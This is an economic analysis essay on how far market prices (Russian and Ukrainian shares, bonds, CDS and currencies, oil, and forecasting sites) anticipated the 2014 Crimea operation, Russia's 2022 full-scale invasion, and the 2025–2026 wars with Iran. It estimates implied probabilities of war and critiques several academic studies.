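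These falls give a rough estimate of the odds of intervention on Friday evening. Gazprom and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, each lost about 2% on 26 February. If the whole index fell by as much, it was near 1,500 the day before. If 1,500 was its value in peace and Monday's 1,289 its value in war, Friday's 1,445 implies a 26% chance of intervention (55/211). The chance is 33% if the wartime value is instead 1,335, the level on the day of the annexation, when fear of a wider war had eased. Both estimates assume that only fear of an invasion moved shares that week, and both are for a day after the operation had begun.

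Investors could hardly have known much sooner. Putin said in a 2015 television documentary that he decided on the operation in the early hours of 23 February. An investor predicting it in January would have had to foresee both that the protesters would topple Yanukovych and that Russia would respond by taking territory, so a small chance was a reasonable estimate then. Friday's price is harder to defend, because unmarked soldiers had by then occupied an airport in Crimea and Russia was holding large exercises near the border. But the soldiers' identity was still officially in dispute. Gulf Times' *Russian Ukrainian assets bounce as tensions ease* reports that Putin was still describing the men who had seized buildings as local forces on 4 March.

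That Tuesday the MICEX regained 43% of Monday's loss. The Moscow Times' *Russian Stocks, Currency Rebound As Putin Mollifies Ukraine Fears* (2014) attributes the rebound to Putin's order to end the exercises and his statement that he saw no immediate need to intervene. One Moscow analyst thought there was no longer a risk of Russian troops entering Kharkiv, in eastern Ukraine. Fox Business' *Russian Stocks Rally as Tension Ebbs* reports that Putin also said Russia was not trying to annex Crimea. Two weeks later he annexed it, and the MICEX rose 4% that day, according to City A.M.'s *Stocks rally after Putin speech despite Crimea tensions*.

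So Monday's panic can't have been mainly about who would govern Crimea. The authorisation covered all of Ukraine, and investors feared a war on the mainland and severe sanctions. A consultant quoted by BRICS Info on 17 March called eastern Ukraine "the red line" for economically damaging measures. Shares had fallen again before the referendum. *Stock Markets Nervous Over Crimean Referendum, Economic Sanctions* (Panin, 2014) puts the loss since the start of March at 17%, which is closer to the index's low during trading on Friday 14 March than to its close that day, about 14% down. Russia's economy minister said that weekend that the risks were already in prices and he expected no further fall. Shares then rose, as US shares had when the wars with Iraq began, probably because the outcome again looked milder than investors had feared.

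By 8 May the MICEX stock index stood at 1,375, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Stocks Rise After Putin Cools Ukraine Fears* (2014). It had recovered two-thirds of what it lost between 28 February and 14 March. The RTS, a similar index priced in dollars, was within about 2% of its February level.

### Invasion or bankruptcy?

Ukrainian prices moved earlier and further, which can look like foresight. Early in the protests, Ukraine's dollar bond due in June 2014 yielded over 18%, according to AJOT's *Ukraine protests increase risks of currency crisis*. By 19 February it yielded 26.72%, according to Kyiv Post's *Five signs of Ukraine's looming financial horror*. The hryvnia lost 22% of its dollar value between the end of 2013 and 26 February, the day before armed men seized the buildings in Crimea. If creditors would lose 60% in a default, the CDS premium of 1,325 basis points implied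 a 22% chance of default each year.

Ukraine was at risk of defaulting even without an invasion. It had about $9 billion of debt to repay in 2014 and only $18 billion of reserves, after spending about 8% of them defending the currency in January alone, according to Reuters' *Ukraine's assets hit, Russia's rouble sets all-time euro low*. It depended on a $15 billion rescue that Russia had promised in December. In late January the two governments shelved a $2 billion instalment, and Russia's finance minister linked further help to Ukraine's unpaid gas bills. The yield on a bond due in 2015 went back up to 16%, according to Institutional Investor's *Political Crisis in Ukraine Leads to Fixed Income Guessing Game*.

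Worries about default also began before the protests. Insurance against default for one year normally costs less per year than insurance for five, because a country's finances have less time to go wrong. For Ukraine this began to reverse after September 2013, and by the end of February 2014 the one-year premium was more than 1,000 basis points higher than the five-year one. These figures come from *Ukraine in pain but China is real danger*, an S&P Global credit commentary of 28 February 2014. It discussed revolution, an IMF rescue and debt restructuring at length, but not a Russian invasion.

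The timing is the best evidence that fear of an invasion was not driving Ukrainian CDS. The premium fell from 1,250 basis points on 21 February to under 1,000 after parliament removed Yanukovych, the event that led Russia to act. Even on 3 March it was lower than on 19 February. The hryvnia, by contrast, hit a record low on 26 February, a day after the CDS premium touched a three-week low. IBTimes UK's *Ukraine currency hryvnia hits record low, debt insurance soars* (2014) attributed this to political uncertainty and the lack of Russian aid.

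The invasion lowered the price of Ukrainian debt, but by less than the jump in short-term yields might suggest. On 3 March the yield on the bond due in June 2014 rose by 17 percentage points to 43%. Yields are annual rates and this bond had only three months left, so its price fell by only about 4 cents on the dollar. If bondholders would lose 60% in a default, that fall implies that the chance of default before June rose by about 6 percentage points. The five-year CDS premium was about 220 basis points above its late-February level, which, assuming the same loss, implies a rise of just under 4 percentage points in the yearly chance of default.

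War risk and default risk are also hard to separate because war can cause default. In *The Economic Costs of Hybrid Wars*, Bluszcz and Valente (2022) compare Ukraine with a weighted mix of similar countries and estimate that the fighting in the Donbas cost it an average of 15.1% of its income per head in 2013–17. In 2015 private creditors accepted a 20% cut in what Ukraine owed them. A Russian government hostile enough to invade would probably also stop lending, so the rise in yields in January may have contained some information about the invasion, but an investor at the time had no way to isolate it.

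Russian assets are a clearer test of whether investors expected an invasion, because few thought Russia would default. Russia had over $490 billion in reserves, and even on 3 March its CDS premium was only about 232 basis points. An invasion would still hurt shareholders in Russian companies, so if investors had expected one, Moscow shares should have fallen before the last week of February.

The rouble is a possible exception. It had already lost nearly 10% in 2014 before the plunge, according to the Associated Press (2014). But other emerging-market currencies had also fallen that winter, and a UBS strategist thought the rouble had suffered because Russia's central bank, unlike others, was doing little to defend it. Stronger evidence comes from Polevoy's note of 27 February, by which time other emerging-market currencies had stabilised while the rouble was still sliding. Even this last-minute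 gap need not reflect fear of war, since Russian banks had lent to Ukrainian companies and stood to lose from a collapse in Ukraine.

### Separating the annexation from the sanctions

Hoffmann and Neuenkirch (2015), in *The Pro-Russian Conflict and its Impact on Stock Returns*, built an index of escalation from internet searches for news about the conflict between 21 November 2013 and 29 September 2014. Shares in both countries fell when the conflict intensified. Escalation and de-escalation accounted for a total variation of 6.5 percentage points in Russian shares and 8.7 in Ukrainian ones. Russian shares lost more than 6.5% on 3 March alone, so an average response to news probably misses much of what happens in a panic. The index also combines the effects of fighting and expected sanctions.

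Price movements within a day can sometimes help separate the effects of events on that day. On 6 March, Crimea's parliament voted to join Russia, and the United States ordered its first asset freezes and visa bans. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Markets Absorb News of U.S. Sanctions With Minimal Losses* (2014) reports that the RTS fell by more than 3% after the vote and had recovered half of that by the evening. Even harmful sanctions can raise share prices if they are milder than investors expected. The same thing happened on 17 March, when the United States and the EU listed only 32 officials between them and the MICEX rose 3.7% by mid-afternoon.

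In *Investor reaction to economic sanctions*, Kim (2019) compared the returns on 21 Russian companies' shares in Moscow and London over the 50 trading days before and after 17 March, which she took as the start of the sanctions. Returns rose after that date, more in London than in Moscow, and trading volume did not change. Kim interprets this as investors demanding a higher return for higher risk. A simpler explanation is that the earlier period includes the crash of 3 March and the later one starts almost at the bottom of the market, so returns would have risen even if the sanctions had had no effect.

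A study of many announcements depends less on any single date. Naidenova and Novikova, in *The Reaction of Russian Public Companies’ Stock Prices to Sanctions Against Russia*, examined 40 large companies and 40 announcements from 2014 to 2016, 26 from the United States, 12 from the EU and two from both. They estimated each share's normal return from a period ending 30 days before the announcement, so that early rumours of sanctions would not affect it. As benchmarks, they tried a world index and the share's own average as well as a Russian index, because bad news for all of Russia would lower the Russian index too and hide part of the effect.

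One study found that American sanctions lowered returns by 0.17 percentage points a day, compared with an average daily return of 0.1%. But for many of the announcements in 2014, the period used to estimate normal returns included the 10.8% fall on 3 March. When the benchmark is the share's own average over about 170 days, that fall alone lowers the expected return by 0.06 percentage points a day, which makes later sanctions look less harmful than they were.

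The evidence on targeted companies is mixed. Naidenova and Novikova found that sanctions against particular companies did not hurt those companies more than others. *Announcements of Sanctions and the Russian Equity Market* studied eight rounds of sanctions against 14 companies and banks, and estimated that the targets lost 5.4% over seven trading days beyond what would otherwise be expected. Both findings can be right if other companies fell nearly as much, for instance because investors took each round as a sign that more companies would be sanctioned.

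Using a world index as the benchmark has another weakness. Nivorozhkin and Castagneto-Gissey (2016), in *Russian stock market in the aftermath of the Ukrainian crisis*, found that the correlation between Russian and foreign share returns fell by 30–50% after the crisis began, so a share's past relation to world markets became a poor guide to its normal return. Later researchers have tried to separate the causes more carefully. Hartwell and Zadorozhna (2024) code military, diplomatic and sanctions events separately in daily data on European shares from 2013. Kagerer, in *The price of geoeconomic dependence*, looks for changes in how gas prices, geopolitical risk and financial prices move together on days with official sanctions announcements, much as Rigobon and Sack did with war news about Iraq. Neither approach can fully solve the problem of 3 March, when investors were selling because they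 expected sanctions that no government had yet announced.

### The war in the Donbas

Investors were slow to expect a larger war in the east. On 14 April, after armed groups began seizing towns there, all-out civil war was still not Bank of America Merrill Lynch's main forecast, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Stock Market Falls Over Looming Ukraine Crisis* (2014). The MICEX fell 1.2% that morning. On 11 August shares in Europe and Asia rebounded because a Russian invasion seemed less likely, according to Fortune's *Global stock markets bounce as war risks recede* (2014). Later that month regular Russian troops entered the Donbas and defeated Ukrainian forces at Ilovaisk.

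Kochnev (2020), in *Smoke on the Market*, tested whether Ukrainian share prices reflected the intensity of the fighting. He modelled the market as switching between two states and found that shares fell on bad news in one but did not react to it in the other. Companies close to the fighting lost value while those elsewhere gained, perhaps because investors moved money from one group to the other. Kochnev concludes that prices did not reflect all the available information and that only inattention can explain this. This is some of the most direct evidence of mispricing from 2014, but it comes from a small market during a war that had already begun.

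By November, when NATO accused Russia of sending in troops and heavy weapons, insuring $10 million of Ukrainian debt for five years cost $3 million upfront and $500,000 a year. Johnson's Russia List's *Ukraine Default Risk Climbing One Year on From Maidan* notes that only Venezuela's debt cost more to insure. If the upfront payment is spread over the years before a likely default, the total premium is roughly 1,500 basis points a year, not far above the 1,325 charged on 19 February, before the war began.

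### What investors may have learned

An investor who sold Russian shares on 3 March and stayed out missed most of a quick recovery. In April the investment firm Research Affiliates compared the crisis with six other modern conflicts and told clients in *The Ukrainian Crisis* that the damage from regionally contained wars tends to be "sharp but relatively short-lived". Kim also reports that the number of foreign investors on the Moscow exchange kept growing in the following years, though the growth came from individuals and the number of foreign institutions fell somewhat.

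This makes it plausible that Crimea shaped investors' estimates before the full-scale invasion of 2022, but it is not direct evidence of what they believed eight years later. The lesson was also less clear by the end of 2014, when oil prices had collapsed, sanctions had tightened, and the RTS had fallen under 800, far below its level in the March panic. Investors who remembered the whole year had little reason to consider Russian shares safe after an invasion.

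If investors did remember mainly the spring, they may have expected an invasion to hurt share prices less without thinking it any less likely. Suppose that an invasion like Crimea would cut Russian shares by 10% and a full-scale war would cut them by 50%. An investor who thinks the two are equally likely if Russia invades expects an invasion to cut shares by 30%. One who thinks an invasion has an 80% chance of being another Crimea expects a fall of 18%. If shares then trade 3% below what they would be worth with no risk of invasion, the first investor's estimate of the chance of an invasion is 10%, and the second's is 17%.

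## Did markets foresee Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022?

Investors partly anticipated Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Moscow shares lost almost a quarter of their value in the three months before the attack on 24 February 2022, then another third that day. Investors had far more warning than before Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Neely (2022), in *Financial market reactions to the Russian invasion of Ukraine*, dates the first public hints to the end of October 2021, when newspapers reported unusual Russian troop movements. The US government then warned of an invasion for most of the next four months.

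Investors had also seen a recent false alarm. In April 2021, Russia held mass drills and built up forces near Ukraine, until it announced that they would return to their bases by 1 May (Tong 2022, *The Repercussions of War Risks*).

The table lists the main events alongside market prices. The last column, from Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022), shows the chance of an invasion in 2022 according to users of that forecasting website. The MOEX is Moscow's main share index, called the MICEX in 2014. Some of its levels, and some exchange rates, are calculated from the next day's percentage change.

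| Date | Troops, warnings and diplomacy | Prices | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Oct 2021 | Newspapers report troop movements | About 70 roubles per dollar | – |
| 19–22 Nov | US shares intelligence with allies on a likely invasion | MOEX falls 3.6% in a day, from about 4,040 | – |
| 10–12 Dec | US intelligence describes plans for 175,000 troops | – | 35% |
| 18 Jan 2022 | A day of US–Russian talks has brought no progress | Russian CDS premiums rising, shares falling | 52% |
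| 23–25 Jan | US evacuates embassy families and puts 8,500 troops on alert | – | – |
| 12 Feb | US withdraws most embassy staff | – | 65% |
| 18–19 Feb | President Biden says he is convinced Putin has decided to invade | MOEX 3,390; 77 roubles | 75% |
| 21 Feb | Putin recognises two breakaway regions and orders troops in | MOEX falls 10.5%; 79 roubles | – |
| 22 Feb | Western governments announce first sanctions | MOEX rises 1.6% to 3,085; Brent oil up to $98 | 89% |
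| 24 Feb | Russia attacks from several sides | MOEX falls 33% to 2,058; 84 roubles; Brent $105 | – |
| 28 Feb | US, EU and Canada freeze Russia's reserves | Moscow exchange shut; 109 roubles | – |
| 8 March | US bans Russian oil and gas | Oil 35% and wheat 45% above 21 Feb | – |

### How much of the fall came before the attack?

Moscow shares first fell sharply on 22 November, three days after the United States shared its intelligence. They had not fallen as fast since April 2020, according to Safiulin's *Sanctions pressure knocks Russian stock markets and ruble out*. The next big fall was on Monday 21 February, when the MOEX lost 10.5%, according to Asia Economy's *Russian Financial Market Turmoil... Stock Market Plunges 10.5% and Government Bond Auction*. On Tuesday it fell more than 9% further during trading but closed higher, according to the Financial Times' *Russian markets sell off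 on mounting sanctions risks* (2022). The Moscow exchange was closed on Wednesday for a public holiday, and the war began on Thursday.

| Share of the total fall | Before 21 Feb | 21–23 Feb | From 24 Feb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow shares, 19 Nov to 24 Feb | 33% | 15% | 52% |
| Rouble against the dollar, late Oct to 28 Feb | 26% | 12% | 62% |
| Hryvnia against the dollar, 1 Nov to 21 July | About 35% in both periods together | – | About 65% |

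The hryvnia's row uses an end date in July because Ukraine's central bank fixed the exchange rate on the morning of the invasion. The currency had already lost about 10% since November, and the bank devalued it by a further 20% in July. The split between losses before and after the invasion is rough because five months of war passed before the devaluation.

If the MOEX was worth 4,040 in peace and 2,058 in war, the two-state formula gives a 33% chance of war on 18 February and 48% on 22 February. These figures are too high if part of the fall since November had other causes, such as the prospect of higher US interest rates. They are also too high for foreigners, whose potential losses were much larger than the fall in the index. LB.ua's *Russian shares take 75% dive on London Stock Exchange* (2022) reports that on 28 February Sberbank's London-listed certificates fell about 75% and Gazprom's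 60%. The Moscow exchange stayed shut to share traders until 24 March. For an investor who expected to lose everything in a war, the same prices implied only a 16% chance of war on 18 February and 24% on 22 February.

Two other facts raise the estimates. The MOEX regained part of its loss on the Friday after the invasion, so 2,058 may be too low a war value for Russian investors. Oil prices were also rising that winter, which normally lifts Russian shares. *Assessing Macro Risks To Markets* (2022), a commentary from 18 January, noted that Russian shares had nevertheless fallen to near a four-year low relative to European shares.

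Credit default swaps gave almost no warning of the invasion. MSCI's *Russian Government Bond Market Flashes Distress* (2022) calculates that their prices implied a 3% chance of a Russian default within a year just before the invasion, and a 56% chance on 1 March. If investors had expected a war to bring a 56% chance of default, a 3% chance of default would have implied at most about a 5% chance of war.

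But investors probably didn't expect war to make default so likely. Russia had almost $640 billion of reserves, and the West had not touched them in 2014. *Investors suck nearly $200 billion out of Russian stocks during Ukraine invasion* (Ismail and Andrianova, 2022) reports that the CDS premium rose to just over 750 basis points on the day of the invasion. If a default loses investors 60%, that premium implies a 12–13% chance of default a year. If investors had expected war to make default that likely, the earlier 3% chance of default implies a chance of war of up to about 24%, in line with the share prices. *Russian-Ukraine fears send CDS debt insurance costs soaring* (Reuters, 2022) reports that the five-year premium reached 1,725 basis points by 4 March and 2,619 by 7 March. Most of the rise therefore came after Western governments had frozen the reserves. Investors had underestimated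 the sanctions at least as badly as the chance of war.

Russia's dollar bonds lost about a third of their value on 24 February, and by early March they traded at 30% of face value or less. Ukraine's bonds did even worse. The yield on its bond due in 2033 rose to 88% on the first day, and the price of its credit default swaps implied a 90% chance of default.

Russian shares also fell more than Ukrainian ones during the build-up and at the start of the war, according to *War build-up and stock returns*. Military threats usually hurt the bonds of the threatened country rather than those of the country making the threat, so fear of sanctions probably explains why Russian shares fell more.

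### Why the second week was worse

Commodity prices gave mixed signals before the war. Neely shows that oil and palladium, a metal Russia exports, rose from December. Wheat hardly moved until the last week of February, although Russia and Ukraine are both major exporters and a war would endanger shipments through the Black Sea. Wheat traders in early February either did not expect a war or did not expect one that would close the ports. Gas prices are harder to interpret because Europe was already short of gas that winter, but war news clearly affected them. In Tong's data, the standard deviation of daily changes in gas futures was 12.8% on days of major war news and 5.8% on other days.

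Wheat prices rose 14% between 21 and 28 February and were up 45% by 8 March. Share indices had fallen about 5% by the end of the first week and more than 10% by the end of the second. Even the cost of insuring US government debt rose, from about 12 to 16 basis points.

Neely infers that investors at first expected a short war and weak sanctions. By the start of March, the Russian advance had bogged down, early peace talks had failed, and Western governments had begun to cut Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments. A long war and a long loss of exports now looked likely, so the Ukrainian army's success in holding out was bad news for buyers of wheat and oil.

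Forecasters outside the market made the same mistake. On the first day of the war, Metaculus users put the chance of Kyiv falling by April as high as 90%, and a few days later still put it at 69%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting*. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that analysts foresaw the attack but badly misjudged the two armies. The low prices of wheat and oil in the first week were therefore consistent with expert opinion.

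Prices generally peaked on 8 March and then lost much of their gains. Neely offers three possible reasons. Traders may have overreacted. They may have priced in something that never happened, such as an early European ban on Russian oil and gas. Or they may not have expected the measures that brought prices down, including the release of 240 million barrels from Western oil reserves. The path of prices fits all three explanations, so the reversal doesn't prove that the peak was a mistake.

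### Two studies of the months before

Two studies of the period before the invasion seem to contradict each other. *Expect the unexpected* (Granat, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) finds that share markets began to price in the war on 6 January, 49 days before it started. Margalef finds that investors in Ukrainian bonds largely failed to anticipate it.

Granat and colleagues use share indices from 63 countries. They start from the idea that traders who expect a war will sell the markets it would hurt most. To find those markets, they treat each index's level on 24 February as its value in war. They first remove the part of each country's returns that four general influences explain (the world market, and the tendency of small, cheap or recently rising shares to do better). They estimate these influences over 250 earlier trading days. For the 100 trading days before the invasion, they then estimate

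change today = a + b · (war value − yesterday's price) + noise

If b is positive, prices are moving towards their war values. They estimate b for successive windows of six to eight trading days and find that it grows as the invasion approaches. To date the start of this movement, they fit a second equation in which the pull towards war values is zero before some day and grows after it. They estimate that day from the data, trying 1,000 sets of starting values to avoid settling on a poor answer. Economania's *The Russo-Ukrainian Crisis*, a summary of the published version, puts the start 50 days before the war.

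However, the estimated pull would grow even if nobody expected a war. The gap between yesterday's price and the war value is the sum of all the remaining daily changes, including today's. If prices move at random and n days remain, today's change will on average be 1/n of the gap. The pull b therefore rises automatically from about 0.01 in October to about 0.18 in the final week. This automatic pull is weaker if prices move unusually far on the day of the invasion, because that day then accounts for more of the gap.

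| Window | b found in the study | b if prices moved at random | The same, if the invasion day had ten times the usual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–15 October | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 16–24 December | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| 27 December – 4 January | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| 5–14 January | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| 17–24 January | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| 25 January – 3 February | 0.032 | 0.051 | 0.035 |
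| 4–11 February | 0.042 | 0.080 | 0.047 |
| 14–23 February | 0.091 | 0.182 | 0.069 |

The date of 6 January comes from a jump in b early that month, but the jump mostly returns b to its random level after an unusually low December. The figure for 17–24 January, when the United States evacuated embassy families from Kyiv, does stand out. The last figure does too if the invasion day was very volatile. This is reasonable evidence of some anticipation, but it doesn't support an exact starting date.

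Margalef starts from a different equation:

bond price = price without disaster risk × discount for disaster risk

He calculates the first term from a country's growth and inflation. He then compares actual bond prices in about 50 countries with these theoretical prices and removes whatever is typical of a country, a date or a bond's maturity. He attributes the remaining difference for each country and date to disaster risk. Finally, he finds the probability of war that best explains this discount across bonds of one to ten years, given his assumptions about the damage a war does.

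The resulting probability for Ukraine was low in December 2021 and reflected "some concern" in the last month and a half before the invasion. It stayed relatively low after the Russian drills in Belarus on 10 February and even after Putin recognised the breakaway regions on 21 February. It jumped only after the invasion had begun.

The level of this estimate is uncertain. The method removes each country's average, so it shows whether Ukraine's bonds were cheaper than usual for Ukraine. Ukraine had been fighting in the Donbas since 2014, so that average probably already included part of the risk of war. The theoretical prices also fit poorly. When they rise by 1%, actual prices rise by only 0.1%, instead of the 1% that a perfect model would give. On the other hand, if investors expected to lose more than the 28% that Margalef assumes, they thought war even less likely than he estimates.

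The two studies are compatible because Granat and colleagues test whether investors ranked countries correctly, while Margalef estimates how likely investors thought the war was. Suppose that a war would cut Polish shares by 10% and leave Japanese shares unchanged. If investors raise their estimate of the chance of war from 2% to 10%, Polish shares fall by 0.8% relative to Japanese ones. A study of 63 countries can detect many small movements like this, all in the right direction. But Polish shares would still fall by about another 9% if war came. The studies' dates also roughly agree, since a month and a half before the invasion is about 10 January.

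The ranking was not obvious to investors, either. Neely was surprised that shares in Finland, Estonia and Lithuania, which border Russia, did not do appreciably worse than those in France and Germany in the first weeks of the war. Tong, who applies Rigobon and Sack's method to 30 days of war news, finds much bigger effects in Poland and Hungary than in Serbia. But his sample runs to 28 February, and the day of the invasion alone accounts for about half or more of the variance of Russian shares on those days, so his results mostly describe the outbreak of the war.

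Tong also suggests that investors anticipated a long war before it began, because war news that lowered the current price of roubles by 1.4% lowered the price for delivery in five years by 7.6%. Most of that difference comes from interest rates, which help determine a currency's forward price. The same news raised Russia's five-year yield by 0.85 percentage points, which by itself lowers the five-year forward price by about 4%.

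### Who still owned Russian assets?

On 22 February 2022, Tim Ash, a strategist at BlueBay Asset Management, thought that many foreign investors still held Russian assets and that hardly any local investors expected an invasion (*Russian markets sell off on mounting sanctions risks*). As Russian troops gathered at the border in 2021, foreigners still owned about 20% of Russia's rouble bonds, down from about 30% in 2019, according to Tong.

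Some of these owners had little choice but to keep their Russian assets. A fund that tracks an emerging-market index has to hold Russian assets while they are in the index, whatever its manager thinks of Putin's intentions. Ten Russian bonds in one Bloomberg index lost more than $9 billion on 24 February. European banks such as Raiffeisen, UniCredit and Société Générale owned whole banks in Russia, which they could not have sold in a few weeks except at a very low price. Owners who can't sell don't move the price, and their holdings are weak evidence of what they believed.

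Others held on to Russian assets, which looked sensible at the time. Russia had low debt, large reserves and rising oil income, and investors who sold in the panic of March 2014 had missed a quick recovery. The economist Gulnur Muradoglu told Global Trading that investors may have drawn "a false sense of security" from comparisons with earlier conflicts.

Investors who had bought insurance against a Russian default could not be sure it would pay. According to IFR's *Dislocation in Russian debt prices suggests CDS won’t work*, insuring a Russian bond for five years in early March cost 38% of the insured sum upfront plus 1% a year, while the bond itself cost about 30% of face value. Someone who bought both would have paid about 68% of face value upfront and, if both contracts worked, received 100% whether or not Russia defaulted. Such a bargain could last only if traders doubted that sanctions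 would allow the contracts to work. Prices after the invasion therefore reflected legal risk as well as default risk, which makes them a poor measure of what the war itself cost bondholders.

### Prices, forecasters and American intelligence

On 19 February, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion at 75%, much higher than the 16–33% that Moscow share prices seem to have implied the day before. The Metaculus forecast had earlier fallen from 52% on 18 January to 44% at the end of the month, although Metaculus describes it as steadily increasing.

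Other forecasters were less confident. Astral Codex Ten reports that the chance of an invasion was only 36% on 14 February on Manifold, where people bet play money. The blog rates Metaculus above Good Judgment, a company that collects forecasts from people with strong records, but the comparison is loose because the questions differed. Good Judgment's forecasts reacted most to news, while those on INFER, another forecasting site, drifted slowly upwards and hardly reacted. On Insight Prediction, a small real-money market, the chance reached 78% on the eve of the invasion, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022). The market's founder thought even that was too low.

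These forecasts and share prices differ less than they seem to, because they concern different events. *900 Forecasters on Whether Russia Will Invade Ukraine* explains that the Metaculus question was whether Russia would invade new territory in Ukraine, so a limited advance in the Donbas could have counted. On 11 February, Metaculus forecasters gave only an 8% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv that year.

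Let 8% be the chance of a full-scale war. On 12 February the chance of any invasion was 65%, which leaves 57% for a smaller one. Suppose that a smaller invasion would cut Moscow shares by 17%, as the Crimean crisis briefly did, and a full-scale war by 49%, the actual fall from November. The expected loss is then

0.57 × 17% + 0.08 × 49% = 13.6%

On 18 February the MOEX was 16% below its November level. If the threat of war caused the whole decline, shareholders were, if anything, slightly more pessimistic than the forecasters. A modest fall in share prices can therefore be consistent with a 75% chance of some invasion.

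The closing price on 22 February looks like a worse forecast. By then forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion at 89%, while the same calculation implies that shareholders put the chance of a full-scale war at about one in four. The US government had been warning of something much bigger than an advance in the Donbas. Tong's timeline mentions fears of a "lightning" attack to seize Kyiv as early as 25 January, and Biden said on 18 February that he expected Russia to target the capital. The Moscow exchange had closed for the weekend by the time he spoke. An investor who fully believed him, and knew how the market would react to an invasion, would have paid about 39% less than Friday's closing price. But shares fell only 10.5% on Monday, and they rose on Tuesday.

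### Was it reasonable to doubt the warnings?

Governments with their own intelligence services doubted the American warnings too. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was still reassuring the public almost until the day of the invasion. The invasion significantly surprised German policymakers, according to *Caught off guard?* (Michaels, 2024). Fund managers could not inspect the intercepts and satellite pictures behind the American claims, and many people remembered that the US government had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. On 16 February, Putin said that some troops were withdrawing, as they had in the spring of 2021.

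Zelensky's reassurances were weaker evidence than they seemed, because he had reason to sound calm whatever he believed. Alarm would have driven money and people out of Ukraine, and the hryvnia was already falling. Investors should have given more weight to what governments did. The American embassy evacuation on 12 February was a stronger signal than his reassurances, because evacuating an embassy is embarrassing and costly if no war follows.

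The best argument for expecting no full-scale invasion was that it would go badly for Russia. The strategist Edward Luttwak said repeatedly that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine. He was right, but he wrongly concluded that Putin would not try. As Astral Codex Ten points out, several commentators who did predict the invasion expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse. To price Russian and Ukrainian assets correctly, an investor had to foresee that Russia would invade, that it would fail to conquer Ukraine, and that the West would freeze the reserves of one of the world's largest economies.

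Prices up to 18 February were reasonable, because many informed people expected no invasion or a small one. The rally on 22 February is much harder to justify. By then Russia had ordered troops across the border, and the United States was still warning of an attack on Kyiv. The MOEX closed that day 50% above the level it fell to two days later.

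## What did prices show before and during the wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026?

Oil traders partly anticipated the American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 but gave little weight to its most expensive consequence, a long interruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Brent crude cost $72 a barrel on the last trading day before the war and $113 four weeks later. In October 2026 the price rose to about $117 as traders prepared for a new American bombing campaign, which had not begun by early December.

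The 2025 war began on 13 June, when Israel made a surprise attack on Iran's military and nuclear sites. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire took effect two days later. The 2026 war began with hundreds of air strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran attacked the Gulf states and blocked most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About 20 million barrels of oil a day had been leaving the Gulf, roughly a fifth of what the world uses.

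The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April, but the United States began a naval blockade of Iran five days later. A memorandum signed on 17 June lifted the restrictions on both sides. Fighting resumed on 8 July, and the United States resumed its blockade on 14 July. Gulf oil exports had largely recovered by October, but the war has not ended.

| Brent, $ a barrel | War of June 2025 | War of 2026 |
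|---|---|---|
| A month before | 67 | 71 |
| About a week before | 66 | 72 |
| Last trading day before | 69 | 72 |
| A week after | 77 | 93 |
| A month after | 70 | 113 |

### Twelve days in June 2025

The price of Brent crude oil rose 4% on 11 June 2025, two days before Israel attacked Iran, when the United States said it would withdraw some of its embassy staff from Baghdad. It rose another 7% on the day of the attack. Between the week before the war and the week after it began, the price rose $11, and about a quarter of that increase had occurred by the day before the attack.

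The increase did not last, because the Strait of Hormuz stayed open. On 23 June Iran answered the American strikes by firing missiles at a US air base in Qatar rather than attacking tankers, and Brent fell 7%. A day later it was at $67, lower than on the eve of the war. Israeli shares rose to record highs during the fighting. Eight months later, traders had this recent example of air strikes on Iran having almost no lasting effect on oil prices when shipping was not interrupted.

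### What did $72 imply?

In January and February 2026 the United States assembled its largest force in the Middle East since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Brent crude, which started the year at about $61 a barrel, rose and fell with the news. It dropped more than 4% on 15 January, when a conflict looked less likely, and nearly 3% on 5 February, when the two governments agreed to talks. It gained 4% on 18 February on fears of disruption and over 2% on 27 February, the last trading day before the war, as the talks dragged on.

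By then the oil price had risen by $11, about a fifth of its total rise to a closing peak of $118. Russian and Ukrainian attacks had also raised oil prices that winter, so only part of the $11 reflected expectations of war with Iran.

The $11 combines two forecasts, that strikes would happen and that they would close the strait. Let s be the chance of strikes and c the chance that strikes lead to a long closure. Suppose that strikes alone would add $5 to the price and a closure $50. Then

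premium = s · [(1 − c) · 5 + c · 50]

Many pairs of s and c give a premium of $11.

| Chance of strikes | Chance that strikes close the strait | Chance of a closure overall |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 70% | 24% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 14% |

So the oil price can't show whether traders estimated the chance of strikes correctly, though an event contract on strikes could. The oil price is better evidence of how likely traders thought a closure was, which seems to have been 14–20%. If they expected a closure to add $90 to the price instead of $50, the estimate in the middle row falls from 17% to 9%.

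The estimate of one in six looks low but defensible. Iran had threatened for decades to close the Strait of Hormuz without doing so, and it had left the strait open while under attack in June 2025. But a government that fears for its survival has less reason to hold back, and the American aims in 2026 included regime change.

The prices of the first few days are harder to justify. On 3 March Brent closed at $81, although Iran had been blocking the strait since the war began. If a quick reopening would have returned oil to $72 and a long closure would have taken it to $113, the $81 price implied less than a one-in-four chance of a long closure. IFR's *Prospect of prolonged Iran conflict ignites inflation concerns* (2026) reports that investors were hoping for a short conflict even though the Trump administration refused to rule out a campaign lasting months. Brent reached $93 on 6 March and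 briefly almost $120 on 9 March. Similarly, in 2022 the second week of the war in Ukraine was worse for markets than the first.

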